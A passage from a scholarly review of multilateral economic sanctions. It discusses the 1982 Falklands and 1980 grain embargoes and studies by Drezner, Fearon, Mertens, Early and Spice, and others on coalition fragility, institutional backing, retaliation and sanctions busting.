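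Ireland cited its policy of neutrality to explain its position (Hansard, 1982). In the Irish parliament on 18 May, a speaker countered that hostilities were no reason to abandon sanctions, since Ireland had supported the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy in 1935 precisely because Italy had gone to war in Abyssinia (Oireachtas, 1982).

Neither state seems to have suffered much for leaving. Colombo came under strong pressure at the meeting, and Britain later made diplomatic representations in Rome, as Hansard (1982) records. But the ministers agreed, at Cheysson's suggestion, to present the outcome as an extension and play down the disagreement. This made the coalition look more solid to Argentina and spared the two governments some embarrassment. Harming their reputations enough to deter them would have required more publicity.

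Exempting Italy and Ireland did not set off a domino effect. *Solidarity, sanctions and misunderstanding* (2020) concludes that the embargo was flexible enough to survive the exemptions. In 1980, by contrast, Argentina's departure from Carter's grain coalition had encouraged other exporters to follow. The Community's procedures probably helped, because they gave two reluctant governments a limited exit and let the others hear that eight members would continue. The embargo also had to last only a short time. Argentina surrendered on 14 June, and the Community ended its sanctions a week later, although Britain had wanted to keep them. Norway, Canada and Australia then lifted theirs, according to Hansard (1982), while the United States and New Zealand continued.

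### Past record and years of membership

Walentek tested whether repeated dealings or a good reputation helps a leading sender find partners. The data cover 1,325 sanctions threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005, of which 285 were multilateral. Walentek used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a sanction being multilateral change with the leading sender's past commitment and its years in the organisation that coordinated the campaign.

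The commitment score averages up to five of the sender's previous cases, each rated from weak to strong. Senders with moderate or strong records are more likely to lead multilateral sanctions. Years of membership in the coordinating organisation have no statistically significant effect on their own. They mainly help senders with weak records, which are about as likely to lead multilateral sanctions as senders with better records at around the median length of membership. An earlier working paper by Walentek reported years of membership as a key predictor on its own, so the membership result depends more on how the model is specified than the result for senders' records does.

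These measures are proxies for the mechanisms. The commitment score measures how firmly a government stood behind earlier sanctions, not whether potential partners noticed. The years of membership are the leading sender's own, and don't show how long it dealt with a particular partner. The data include a coordinating organisation for only 353 cases, so Walentek also uses the number of organisations a state belongs to and its total years in them. Both alternatives give similar results, but these could reflect issue linkage across organisations as easily as repeated dealings within one.

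Because the test concerns recruitment, the Falklands embargo would count as multilateral whether Italy and Ireland had stayed or left.

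## Why coalitions without institutional backing may do worse than one country alone

Recruiting partners is worthwhile only if it makes the target more likely to concede. By the late 1990s, statistical studies had found no significant positive link between cooperation and success. Drezner's 2000 review counted at least four studies in which successful sanctions had attracted the least cooperation. The United States had by then spent fifty years paying and pressing other governments to join its sanctions, and much of that effort was wasted if sanctions worked better without them.

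Drezner concluded that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's four-level cooperation scale measured something real, although critics had attacked the coding of their cases and bad data could have produced this pattern. The scale tracks the sanctioning states' combined share of the target's trade, which was 38 per cent where the leading sender got modest cooperation and 18 per cent where it got none. Drezner therefore looked for the explanation in how cooperation works.

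### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

He started from the distinction between bargaining and enforcement problems drawn by James Fearon, whose work on audience costs Martin had also used. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that states trying to cooperate almost always face first one and then the other. They must choose among several agreements that would each leave everyone better off, and then stop one another from breaking the one they chose. A repeated prisoner's dilemma describes only the enforcement problem because it takes the terms of the agreement as given.

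In Fearon's model, two states hold out for different deals, and the one that gives up sooner accepts the other's. One state gets x from the deal it prefers and y from the other deal. The second state gets 1 − x and 1 − y. While they wait, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year, and they discount future gains at a yearly rate r. If neither gives up at once, the expected delay in years is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

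With x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and waiting costs of 0.2 each, this comes to 0.4/r, which is four years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and eight years at 5 per cent. Patient governments hold out longer because a better deal is worth more to them and waiting hurts them less. They are also less likely to cheat after agreeing. An organisation whose members expect to deal with one another for many years may therefore make a sanctions agreement harder to reach, although members are more likely to keep it.

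Fearon notes that governments have no reason to haggle over an agreement they expect to fail, and may accept any terms with no intention of keeping them. A quick and generous pledge to join a sanctions campaign may therefore be a sign that the government doesn't intend to keep it.

### Three explanations for the missing benefit

Coalitions may do worse because cooperation is more common in hard disputes. A leading sender tries hardest to find partners when the stakes are high, which is also when the target is least willing to give way. Drezner's example is Iran after 1984. The United States persuaded Japan and its NATO allies to deny Iran advanced military and nuclear technology, but Iran would not concede on what it regarded as its sovereignty. On this account, the partners themselves do not make sanctions less effective. Cooperation should then be more common in disputes over territory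 or between hostile states, and sanctions should last longer when senders cooperate.

Alternatively, the leading sender may have to make its demand rigid to recruit partners. Governments with different interests can often agree on a principle, but they can't then compromise without abandoning it. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two islands. The coalition had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty, so it had to refuse, whatever the offer's merits. An organisation's involvement should make this problem worse, because a compromise would also damage the principles on which the organisation rests. If this explanation is right, organisations should be more willing to back sanctions when the leading sender alleges a violation of sovereignty, and those sanctions should last longer.

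The coalition may also fail to enforce its own sanctions. If smuggling is the main weakness, adding partners to an ad hoc coalition should not increase the target's losses, but if the main weakness is backsliding, the coalition should win smaller concessions than one country acting alone.

Any of these explanations could explain why cooperation brings no benefit on average, but they imply different effects of institutional backing. Backing should make cooperation less effective if rigid demands are the problem, and more effective if enforcement is. It should make no particular difference if coalitions merely tend to form over hard disputes.

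### Waiting for the coalition to break

The backsliding explanation depends on the target's expectations. Suppose the target would lose 20 by conceding. If it refuses, it loses a fixed amount each year until the sanctions end. If we ignore discounting and treat the first year of sanctions as certain, its expected total loss from refusing is that yearly loss divided by the chance each year that the sanctions end.

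| Who imposes sanctions | Target's yearly loss | Yearly chance that sanctions end | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading sender alone | 2 | 8% | 25 |
| Ad hoc coalition | 4 | 25% | 16 |
| Coalition with institutional backing | 4 | 8% | 50 |

The target concedes when the leading sender acts alone, because it would lose 25 by holding out. But it waits out the ad hoc coalition, even though that coalition does twice as much damage each year. Drezner compares unilateral sanctions to a small, sturdy stick and ad hoc sanctions to a large, brittle one.

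The comparison assumes that the leading sender gives up when its partners do. If it instead carries on for as long as it would have alone, its own sanctions cost the target 25, the partners' add another 8 before they leave, and the target concedes. Partners who join and then leave can make a campaign weaker than a unilateral one only if their departure weakens the leading sender's resolve, or if recruiting them changes the dispute in some other way. Drezner argues that a leading sender will often back down rather than remain isolated.

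He also expects larger coalitions to be more fragile because each partner matters less, cheating is harder to detect, and a lone defector earns more. In the earlier example of competing suppliers, four sellers that all trade with the target earn 5.76 each, while a sole seller earns 36. Martin's contagion result suggests that states join partly because others have joined, so one state's departure may also lead others to leave.

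Institutional backing should discourage the target from holding out, because it no longer expects the coalition to split. Drezner's example of a sturdy coalition, NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, only partly supports this. The allies stayed together despite domestic pressure in Greece and Italy, perhaps because of NATO's mandate, but a Yugoslav official said afterwards that Belgrade had "never thought NATO would stay united" through ten weeks of bombing.

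### The test on 110 episodes

Drezner's checks gave little support to either bargaining explanation. Cooperation was not significantly more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, and it was not associated with longer sanctions. Claims about sovereignty did not significantly predict institutional backing or the length of the sanctions. These checks are indirect because nobody can observe how determined the two sides were.

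Drezner's main test covers the same 110 episodes between 1914 and 1990, including the 24 with institutional backing. He measured the outcome in two ways. The first is how far the target met the leading sender's demand. The second, concession size, also accounts for how much the sender demanded, so major concessions on a major demand count as much as full acceptance of a minor one.

Like Martin, Drezner used ordered probit, here with a higher score making larger concessions more likely. For concession size, the coefficient on cooperation is −0.594. The coefficient on cooperation with backing is +0.915, and the coefficient on backing itself is −1.396, which is not statistically significant. Each step up the cooperation scale therefore lowers the score by 0.594 in an ad hoc coalition and raises it by 0.321 (0.915 − 0.594) in a backed one. The scale runs from 1 to 4, so the −1.396 describes backing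 at a cooperation level of zero, which no episode can have. It makes sense only in combination with the other terms:

| Cooperation | Without backing | With backing |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | −0.594 | −1.075 |
| Minor (2) | −1.188 | −0.754 |
| Modest (3) | −1.782 | −0.433 |
| Significant (4) | −2.376 | −0.112 |

One country acting alone scores −0.594. The widest ad hoc coalition scores 1.782 lower, while the widest coalition with institutional backing scores only 0.482 higher. Backed sanctions with minor cooperation score slightly worse than unilateral ones. In a dispute where one country acting alone has an even chance of winning a concession of a given size, the widest ad hoc coalition would have about a 4 per cent chance of winning it, and the widest backed coalition about 69 per cent.

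The estimated harm is also much more certain than the estimated gain. The published t-statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.0 for the drop of 1.782. Drezner did not test the rise of 0.482, which combines three coefficients.

He wrote that cooperation has a positive and significant effect on concessions when an organisation supports it. However, the significant coefficient of 0.915 shows only that cooperation works differently with backing than without it. The estimated effect of cooperation in backed campaigns is 0.321. If the estimates for backed and ad hoc campaigns were independent, its standard error would be about 0.36, so the data would be compatible with no benefit. On the simpler measure of success, even the difference between backed and ad hoc cooperation narrowly misses significance (p = .065), while the harm from ad hoc cooperation remains significant.

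All these comparisons hold the target's economic losses constant, although countries usually seek partners in order to inflict greater losses. Drezner's separate estimates allow a rough correction. Each step of cooperation adds about 0.735 per cent of national product to the target's losses, and each extra per cent lost raises the concession score by 0.206. After this correction, the widest ad hoc coalition scores about 1.33 lower than a country acting alone, and the widest coalition with institutional backing scores about 0.82 higher. In the dispute where a country acting alone has an even chance, the ad hoc coalition's chance is 9 per cent and the backed coalition's is 79 per cent.

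Drezner describes the resulting choice as a knife edge. A leading sender that recruits partners in the hope of winning institutional backing may end up with a coalition but no mandate. If failure leaves it with the widest ad hoc coalition, the corrected figures imply that the attempt is better than acting alone only when the chance of winning the mandate is above roughly 58 per cent. The exact figure is not very reliable, but the calculation explains how governments could reasonably keep building coalitions that often do badly.

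### The grain embargo

Drezner's main example of backsliding is the American grain embargo of 1980, which had no institutional backing. In October 1979 the United States had agreed to let the Soviet Union buy up to 25 million tonnes of American wheat and corn over the following year. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter (1980), in *Memorandums From the President on Shipments of Agricultural Commodities*, ordered a halt to shipments beyond the 8 million tonnes a year guaranteed by a 1975 agreement, blocking 17 million tonnes.

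The other large exporters could replace much of this grain. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community sent representatives to Washington on 12 January. In Drezner's account, Argentina reluctantly joined the pledge of restraint because it believed the others would, then abandoned it to earn the 25 per cent premium the Soviets paid.

The economist Willard Cochrane gave a different account later that year. According to Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, the exporters agreed not to replace the blocked grain "with Argentina dissenting". A State Department review reconciles the two versions to some extent. Gates (1981), in *Cabinet Meeting on Grain Embargo*, forwarded it to the director of central intelligence a year after the embargo began. In the department's version, Argentina rejected cooperation in public, gave Washington confidential assurances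 about a limit on its sales, and then exceeded the limit. In July 1980 it signed a five-year agreement to supply at least 4.5 million tonnes of grain and soybeans a year. (Drezner dates the agreement to April.)

If Argentina never publicly joined, its sales were sanctions busting by an outsider, and also broke a private promise. This distinction matters for the theory because an organisation's hold over its members does not restrain a supplier that stays out. Price may not have been Argentina's only reason for refusing. Gilbert's *From Condemnation to Conformity* links the refusal to the open hostility that followed Carter's sanctions over the Argentine military's human rights abuses. The State Department also noted that Washington had not consulted Argentina before announcing the embargo. Even so, American officials were still urging "continued Argentine restraint" on grain in September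 1980, according to a diplomatic record in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1980).

Canada, Australia and the European Community fit the definition of backsliding better. In January they promised not to replace American grain, but under pressure from their farmers they soon committed only to keeping sales at a vague "normal" or current level. Drezner, drawing on the political scientist Robert Paarlberg, writes that Argentina's profits led the others to follow, Australia first and then Canada. In the State Department's account, Canada stopped cooperating in November, when it decided to sell record amounts, while Australia and the Community waited to see what the new American administration would do.

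The embargo did reduce Soviet supplies for a while. The Soviet Union still imported a record 31 million tonnes, as Drezner points out, but its harvest had fallen from 237 to 179 million tonnes, and Cochrane reports an estimate that imports would have reached 37.5 million without the embargo. In the first half of 1980, the embargo cut American shipments by about 12 million tonnes, and other suppliers replaced about half of that.

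This effect then faded. The State Department estimated that the embargo had denied the Soviet Union 8 to 9 million tonnes of grain in its first year. For 1980–81, it expected that continuing the embargo would reduce imports by only 2 million tonnes, from 36 million to 34 million. It attributed the recovery in late 1980 to large Argentine shipments, faltering Canadian cooperation, gaps in the Community's controls and sales by minor suppliers. Drezner's theory predicts this kind of decay, although outsiders and loopholes contributed to it as well as partners who changed their minds.

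President Reagan ended the embargo on 24 April 1981, less than sixteen months after it began, according to farmdoc daily's *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*. Drezner argues that fading support abroad had made it harder for the United States to continue. The State Department did list winding down allied cooperation "before it collapses" among the advantages of lifting the embargo. But Reagan had promised during his campaign to end the embargo, and American farmers wanted him to. The department also expected Australia's and the Community's future cooperation to depend largely on the American position. On this evidence, the United States undermined its partners by losing resolve at least as much as they undermined it by leaving.

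The Soviet Union waited out the embargo without withdrawing from Afghanistan. The CIA's notes for the cabinet meeting put the extra cost to the Soviets by October 1981 at nearly $1 billion, and the loss of meat production at almost 4 per cent of supply. Even a firmer coalition might have achieved no more. Cochrane doubted that the embargo would noticeably hamper the Soviet war effort, and withdrawal was a very large concession to demand in return for grain.

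### Whether backsliding explains the result

Drezner infers backsliding from the target's failure to concede. The dates when each partner left the coalition would be a more direct test, and would also distinguish coalitions that fell apart from those that held together and still failed.

If backing prevents collapse, one might expect backed sanctions to last longer. Drezner estimates that they last about 60 per cent longer, other things equal, but the range of uncertainty runs from a third shorter to nearly four times as long. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because sanctions can end when the coalition collapses or when the target concedes, and backing is supposed to make collapse less likely and concession more likely.

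The figures on targets' economic losses are evidence against smuggling as the main problem. Without institutional backing, the average loss rose from 1.04 per cent of national product when the leading sender acted alone to 3.27 per cent in the widest coalitions. Drezner therefore favours backsliding, in which partners abandon the coalition, as the explanation. But targets of the widest coalitions with institutional backing lost only slightly more, 3.73 per cent. If many partners had been leaving the coalitions without backing, the gap would probably be wider, unless the estimates mostly reflect the early months of each episode. A target might hold out because it expects departures that never happen, but researchers would need evidence of what its leaders believed to show this.

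The ad hoc campaigns may also have been harder to win from the start. The Soviet Union, for example, was unusually difficult to coerce, and it could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself, so a campaign against it could not obtain a UN mandate. Drezner's regression controls for the target's losses, its relations with the leading sender and whether it received outside aid, but not for how much aid it received or whether a great power was protecting it. If organisations mostly back campaigns against isolated targets, backed coalitions will look more effective even if the backing does nothing to keep partners in.

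In Fearon's model, governments negotiate seriously only over agreements they expect to be enforceable, so the serious attempts at cooperation that researchers observe should mostly be ones that could be enforced. Drezner's finding implies the opposite for ad hoc sanctions. This may be because leading senders were gambling on getting a mandate, or because partners made easy promises that they never expected to keep, as Canada and Australia perhaps did in January 1980.

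The episodes end in 1990, before the UN embargo on Yugoslavia and the many other sanctions that the Security Council ordered after the Cold War.

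## What later studies found, and which institutions restrain their members

Studies published after 2000 cast doubt on the pattern Drezner had tried to explain, that coalitions did worse than countries acting alone. In a larger and newer collection of cases, coalitions succeed more often than single countries, so researchers had to ask when partners help and whether an organisation's backing contributes to their success.

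### Several demands and no common position

Miers and Morgan (2002), in *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success*, explained how coalitions can fail even when no partner cheats. They used spatial models, in which each government has a preferred outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it. The outcome may vary along one dimension, such as how many troops the target withdraws, or along several.

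A coalition with a single demand can usually settle on a position. Suppose three governments would ideally like the target to withdraw 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its troops from a disputed area. If they decide by majority, 80 per cent beats every other figure because two of the three always prefer it, so the target can't win over a majority by offering 70.

Such a position may not exist when there are several demands. Suppose one government cares only about the troops, another only about prisoners, and a third only about compensation for seized property. The target is willing to make six units of concessions in total.

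| Package | Troops | Prisoners | Compensation | Who prefers it to the package above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Troops and prisoners | 3 | 3 | 0 | The troops and prisoners governments |
| Mostly troops | 5 | 0 | 1 | The troops and compensation governments |
| Equal shares again | 2 | 2 | 2 | The prisoners and compensation governments |

A majority supports each change, and after three changes the coalition is back where it started. Political scientists call the general result the chaos theorem. When a group decides several issues by majority, usually no package beats all the others.

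The target can take advantage of this. If it offers 2.5 units on troops, 2.5 on prisoners and nothing on compensation, it gives up five units instead of six, and two of the governments still get more than they would from equal shares. Those two have a reason to settle and leave the third to carry on alone. A single country making all three demands can't be split this way.

An organisation can keep the common position stable by limiting who may propose changes or requiring every member's consent to them. In the example, a consent rule would preserve the equal shares, since any other division of the six units gives some government less. It would also make the coalition's demands more rigid, which Drezner had considered as a possible reason for failure.

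In Walentek's summary of the prediction, coalitions with one demand should do better than a single country even without an organisation, but coalitions with several demands should do better only if they work through an organisation. Miers and Morgan reported that, in a simple test, the historical record was consistent with their main hypothesis.

From outside, this kind of breakdown would look much like backsliding. A government that resumes trade once its prisoners are home has left the coalition, but the target won it over with a concession rather than a profitable contract. Inspections and trade figures would not prevent that, so members would have to agree beforehand not to settle separately.

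### A larger dataset and a different answer

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, returned to the question using the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which records threatened as well as imposed sanctions. The version they used had 888 cases, 522 of them imposed. They found that multilateral sanctions were more likely than unilateral ones to change the target's policy. According to Walentek, the advantage was clearest in security disputes. A later expansion of the dataset to 1,412 cases gave the same general result.

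They also tested three explanations for the earlier pattern. PoliSciData's *New Data Suggests Multilateral Sanctions Often Outperform Unilateral Ones*, a summary of the article, reports support for the spatial one. Coalitions did best when they pursued one issue, or several through an institution.

Few multilateral cases involve several issues, however, and Walentek warns that coding errors could account for their poor record. TIES coders have to judge what the senders really wanted and whether they got it. The political scientist Robert Pape had criticised the older data for leaving so much room for the same kind of judgement.

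The two datasets also differ in coverage. TIES counts a threat that works before anyone imposes sanctions as a success, but such a case doesn't show whether the coalition can hold together. Drezner's explanation concerns what happens after partners have started losing trade. Coalitions could therefore succeed with threats and still break up when they have to carry them out.

Some policy writers now treat the benefit of cooperation as established. Peez, who describes a steep decline in joint American and European sanctions, calls multilateral cooperation a key determinant of success. The newer data are compatible with that view, but they don't show how much the partners contributed to the success.

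### Easy disputes, hard disputes and powerful senders

In Walentek's 2022 sample, also drawn from TIES, 56 per cent of the 285 multilateral cases succeeded, compared with 35 per cent of the 1,040 unilateral ones. If the cases are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this 21-point gap runs from about 15 to 27 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still be due to differences in the kinds of dispute in each group.

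Success rates of 56 per cent for multilateral sanctions and 35 per cent for unilateral ones do not show whether partners help, because the two groups may contain different shares of easy disputes. Suppose that sanctions succeed in 65 per cent of easy disputes and 20 per cent of hard ones, however many countries take part. If four-fifths of the multilateral cases and one-third of the unilateral cases are easy, the overall success rates are exactly 56 and 35 per cent, even though partners have added nothing. If only one-fifth of the multilateral cases are easy, partners would have to raise the chance of success by 27 percentage points in both easy and hard disputes to produce the same 56 per cent.

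Selection could work in either direction. Coalitions may form mainly over hard disputes, as Drezner argued again in 2003, although his earlier checks had given the idea little support. Or several governments may independently decide to sanction a target because it is weak. This is one way that what Martin called coincidence can arise, and it would fill the multilateral group with easy targets.

Institutional backing brings its own selection problem. A 2023 study by Jeong, which Mertens cites, finds that senders with larger economies are more likely to obtain an organisation's support. These senders can use side payments and threats to influence what an organisation discusses and decides. They can also do more economic damage to the target, so a backed campaign may succeed because of who leads it rather than because of the backing.

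Mertens notes that, to win an organisation's support, leading senders may also have to compromise on what they demand of the target and how severe the sanctions will be. A milder demand is easier to meet, so researchers who count concessions without allowing for the size of the demand may credit the organisation's support with successes that came from asking for less. Drezner tried to avoid this by measuring the size of concessions.

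The European Union shows another effect of having to agree first. In *How Many Hands to Make Sanctions Work?*, Weber and Schneider (2020) compare European and American sanctions and find that conflicting economic interests among the Union's members make it less likely to impose sanctions, and that its threats are less credible than American ones. A target can reasonably doubt the Union's threats because any member government could block the sanctions.

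An organisation may therefore weaken a campaign at the threat stage and strengthen it later. The European sanctions on record have already survived members' objections, so they are probably more durable than a random sample of those that European governments considered. Comparing only imposed sanctions would miss the threats that targets ignored and the campaigns that members blocked.

### Whether backing protects senders from retaliation

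Organisations might also help partners by making the target less likely to retaliate. Mertens tests this in a working paper using TIES, counting any sanctions the target imposes on a sender within 365 days as countersanctions. Mertens treats each coalition member as a separate observation, and the main sample includes only 73 cases of countersanctions.

Mertens worries that governments consider possible retaliation when deciding which threats to carry out. A weak country may back down if it expects countersanctions, or may go ahead only once an organisation supports it. The main analysis therefore uses a Heckman selection model, which has two linked equations to predict whether the sender carries out its threat and, if it does, whether the target retaliates. The model allows unmeasured influences on the two decisions to be related.

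To help separate the decisions, the first equation includes two variables that the second leaves out: how long the threat lasted and whether the demand was vague. This works only if neither directly affects retaliation. That is plausible for the length of the threat but less certain for vagueness, because a target that doesn't know how to get sanctions lifted may have more reason to retaliate.

The score for retaliation depends on relative economic size. Let w be the natural logarithm of the target's national product divided by the coalition's, so that a higher w means a weaker coalition. Let B be 1 if an organisation supports the sanctions and 0 if none does. Leaving out the control variables, the estimated score is

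0.165w − 0.855B − 0.151wB.

Backing lowers the score by 1.02 when the coalition is a third of the target's size (w is about 1.1), but by only 0.16 when it is a hundred times the target's size (w is about −4.6).

Mertens converts the scores into probabilities for senders near the two ends of the range. At the strong end, the sender's economy is more than a hundred times larger than the target's, and at the weak end it is less than a third of the target's size.

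| | Very strong sender | Weak sender |
|---|---|---|
| Without an organisation's support | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| With an organisation's support | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Backing is associated with an average reduction of 3.8 percentage points across all the cases. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences on imposing sanctions and on retaliating is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a substantial correlation.

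Organisations may also choose to support sanctions that were unlikely to meet retaliation anyway. Mertens addresses this with a model that predicts an organisation's support and the target's retaliation together, using the number of organisations the sender belongs to as one predictor of support. The results support the same conclusion, but a country with many memberships probably also has more friends and trading partners, which could deter retaliation directly.

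In this model, senders that are weak relative to their targets are more likely to obtain support. This is compatible with Jeong's results, because Jeong measured absolute size, and a sender with a large economy can still face a target with a larger one.

In another check, Mertens follows each pair of sender and target over eleven years, which controls for anything about the pair that stays constant. The overall effect of backing is no longer statistically significant once Mertens lets it vary with relative size. The extra protection for weak senders is small but still significant. The evidence that backing helps weak senders is therefore stronger than the evidence that it deters retaliation in general.

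Mertens gives examples of how this might work. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion of trade sanctions on the United States over its food-labelling rules. The American economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined, but its government did not retaliate. The organisation's rules barred retaliation, and American officials argued for repealing the labelling law to comply.

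The Colombian example is less convincing. In 2024 Colombia halted coal exports to Israel, citing orders from the International Court of Justice. The court had told Israel to prevent acts that could constitute genocide in Gaza, but it had not endorsed a coal embargo, so Colombia's measure lacked institutional backing in the usual sense. Israel may also have had other reasons for not responding.

This kind of protection would only slightly reduce a partner's temptation to quit. In the earlier example of two suppliers, each sanctioning state loses 5 to countersanctions. If backing cuts the chance of retaliation from 12.2 to 1.7 per cent, the expected loss falls from about 0.6 to 0.1. The partner would still gain 10 by returning to the target's market while the other state kept its sanctions. Backing would matter more to a government that feared one especially damaging form of retaliation, such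 as the loss of its gas supply.

### Five organisations and their members

Many of these studies record only whether an organisation took part. Mansfield had already argued in *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* that an institution's effect is likely to depend partly on its type. Early and Robert Spice tested one version of this idea in *Economic Sanctions, International Institutions, and Sanctions Busters*, expecting small organisations to be better than large ones at stopping their members from undercutting sanctions.

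Early described the study for a general audience in Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions*. The study covers 164 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2002. For each, he and Spice asked which outside states became extensive sanctions busters through trade. They also examined whether belonging to an organisation, and being obliged by it to impose sanctions, made a state more or less likely to become one.

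Early and Spice looked at the five organisations most active in imposing sanctions. They classed the European Union and the Arab League as small, and the United Nations, the Organization of American States and the main African regional organisation as large. They found that sanctions imposed by the European Union and the Arab League were very effective at keeping their members from sanctions busting, but found no such effect for any of the large organisations.

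When the European Union stayed out of a campaign, its members were significantly more likely than other states to become sanctions busters, since they had the means and the motive to profit from the target's isolation. This result is the more informative of the two because members with little interest in the trade should have stayed out of it even without an obligation. Early points to Iran, where several European countries had been sanctions busters before the Union joined the American campaign and the economic damage grew.

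Early and Spice found no evidence that UN obligations restrained members, but this doesn't establish that the obligations had no effect. The Security Council may get involved when sanctions busting is already widespread, which would hide some of the restraint it achieves. A UN resolution might also forbid only certain goods, so a state could expand its other trade with the target without breaking its obligation.

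The UN may also work through smaller organisations, as it did when Resolution 502 helped Britain win over its European partners in 1982. If a Security Council vote persuades the European Union to impose sanctions and the Union then restrains its members, a statistical comparison may attribute the whole effect to the Union. Early concludes that governments worried about sanctions busting would do far better to seek European support than UN support. This is sound advice if they can have only one, but it may undervalue the UN vote if that vote brings the Europeans in.

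### Size, shared interests or legal force

Early and Spice explain the difference between organisations mainly by size. An organisation with few members can watch each of them more closely and concentrate its side payments on the few that might otherwise defect. A large organisation has to spread the same staff and money across many more possible sanctions busters. According to Early, this is why states routinely violated the UN sanctions on Libya and Iraq.

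Five organisations are a small sample for testing an explanation based on size. If size made no difference and two of the five restrained their members for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one in ten chance that those two were the small ones. The study has many more observations of individual states, but these don't add to the number of organisations. A better test would follow each organisation as it grew. The European Community started with six members and the Union had fifteen by 2002, so if size matters, its ability to restrain them should have weakened.

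Early also suggests that small organisations have a stronger consensus about whom to sanction. This explanation differs from size, because members who agree might comply without any monitoring. The Arab League's boycott of Israel, for example, expressed a hostility that most of its members already shared. The European Union's need for agreement, which Weber and Schneider emphasise, also tends to filter out campaigns that a member strongly opposes. Its members may keep to the sanctions because the organisation acts only when they are willing.

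European states may comply with sanctions because they already agree with them, rather than because the organisation restrains them. Their high rate of sanctions busting at other times doesn't rule this out, since they may trade with targets they don't mind and support sanctions against those they do. Researchers could test the organisation's effect by looking at members that disliked a particular campaign but were still obliged to take part. If those members also held back, the organisation did more than record an agreement. Italy and Ireland in 1982 come close to such a case, since they promised to stop Argentine goods from getting around the embargo even after they had left it. But their promise also reflects their wider ties to the other members.

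Regional institutions don't seem to restrain their members just because those members are close neighbours. Early and Spice found no restraining effect in the Organization of American States or its African counterpart. Their members may have disagreed more about particular targets, or the organisations may have had less to offer members or threaten them with.

Whether an institution's decisions are legally binding explains the pattern even less well. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but its obligations are among those that were not found to restrain members. How sanctions are put into law and enforced may matter more. A European regulation applies directly as law inside the member states, so a company that ignores it can face customs officials and courts at home. A Security Council resolution usually depends on each government to pass and enforce its own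 rules. This difference could explain part of the European result, but the Arab League also restrained its members, and it has no comparable legal system.

The two organisations may have succeeded for different reasons, the European Union through law and economic ties and the Arab League through shared hostility to the target. But each can restrain only its own members. A European embargo does little to a target that can buy the same goods from Turkey or China, so a small organisation is most useful when its members include the target's main alternative suppliers.

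### Governments that don't want to enforce

The studies so far focus mostly on governments, but firms carry out the trade that sanctions restrict. Early and Cilizoglu (2020) note in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that research on how governments design and enforce sanctions has grown in recent years. Bapat and Kwon (2015) modeled firms as a third player alongside the sender and the target. They argued that a sender may be reluctant to enforce sanctions against its own firms when enforcement would put those firms at a disadvantage to foreign rivals.

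The two-supplier example shows how this could affect a coalition. Suppose both states ban exports to the target but neither enforces the ban, and their firms can still reach the target through third countries at an extra cost of 3 a unit. Each state's firms ship 3 units and earn 9. If one state starts enforcing its ban strictly, its firms earn nothing, while the other state's firms ship 4.5 units and earn 20.25. The target's imports fall only from 6 units to 4.5.

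If both governments enforced the sanctions strictly, the trade would stop completely. But each can improve its own firms' position by enforcing less strictly than its partner, while still declaring full support for the sanctions. The original dilemma therefore recurs among the coalition's members. An organisation's resolution settles what members must forbid, but it may not affect how many inspectors or prosecutors they assign to enforcement.

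This also affects measures of cooperation. Studies that count the countries taking part, or record what governments promised at the outset, give a high score to a coalition of ten governments that all announce an embargo, even if only three enforce it. Early and Spice partly avoid this problem because they look at trade.

### Whether targets are waiting at all

Drezner's argument assumes that targets look ahead and wait for a fragile coalition to break. Most formal theories of sanctions similarly assume that senders and targets choose their actions partly by predicting each other's. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) question this more basic assumption and test it.

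They started from a model that Morgan and Anne Miers had presented in 1999. In it, a sender threatens sanctions, and the target either gives in or holds out. If the target holds out, the sender either imposes the sanctions or backs down. If the sender imposes them, the target either complies or stands firm. Some targets are tough and will never comply. Others are weak and would comply once sanctions began, but may hold out at first, hoping the sender will think they are tough and back down.

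The sender has to impose sanctions often enough to make this bluff unattractive. Suppose a weak target gains v if the sender backs down and loses c if it suffers sanctions for a short time and then complies. It is indifferent between bluffing and giving in when the sender imposes sanctions with probability

v / (v + c).

If v is 10 and c is 5, the probability is about 67 per cent. If c rises to 10, it falls to 50 per cent. Senders should therefore carry out their threats less often when the sanctions would hurt the target more. A target that holds out against a very damaging threat is probably tough, and sanctions against it would be wasted.

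Morgan and Kobayashi derived six predictions of this kind and tested them on 625 threats in TIES. Targets gave in to 134. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491 cases, and 93 of those sanctions succeeded. Contrary to the model, senders were more likely to impose sanctions when the sanctions would cost the target more, and threats were less likely to succeed when the issue was important to the sender.

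There was more support for the model's prediction that threats succeed less often when the sanctions would be costly for the sender, but this result was no longer statistically significant once control variables were added. The paper concluded that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory expects.

Their measures leave some room for doubt. They couldn't observe how much each side cared about an issue, so they inferred it from the type of dispute. They treated the target's military actions, territorial conflicts and supplies of weapons to others as important to the sender, but all three are also on their list of issues important to the target. A threat over territory may fail because the target cares so much about keeping the territory, and the test of threats doesn't separate this from the effect of the sender's resolve.

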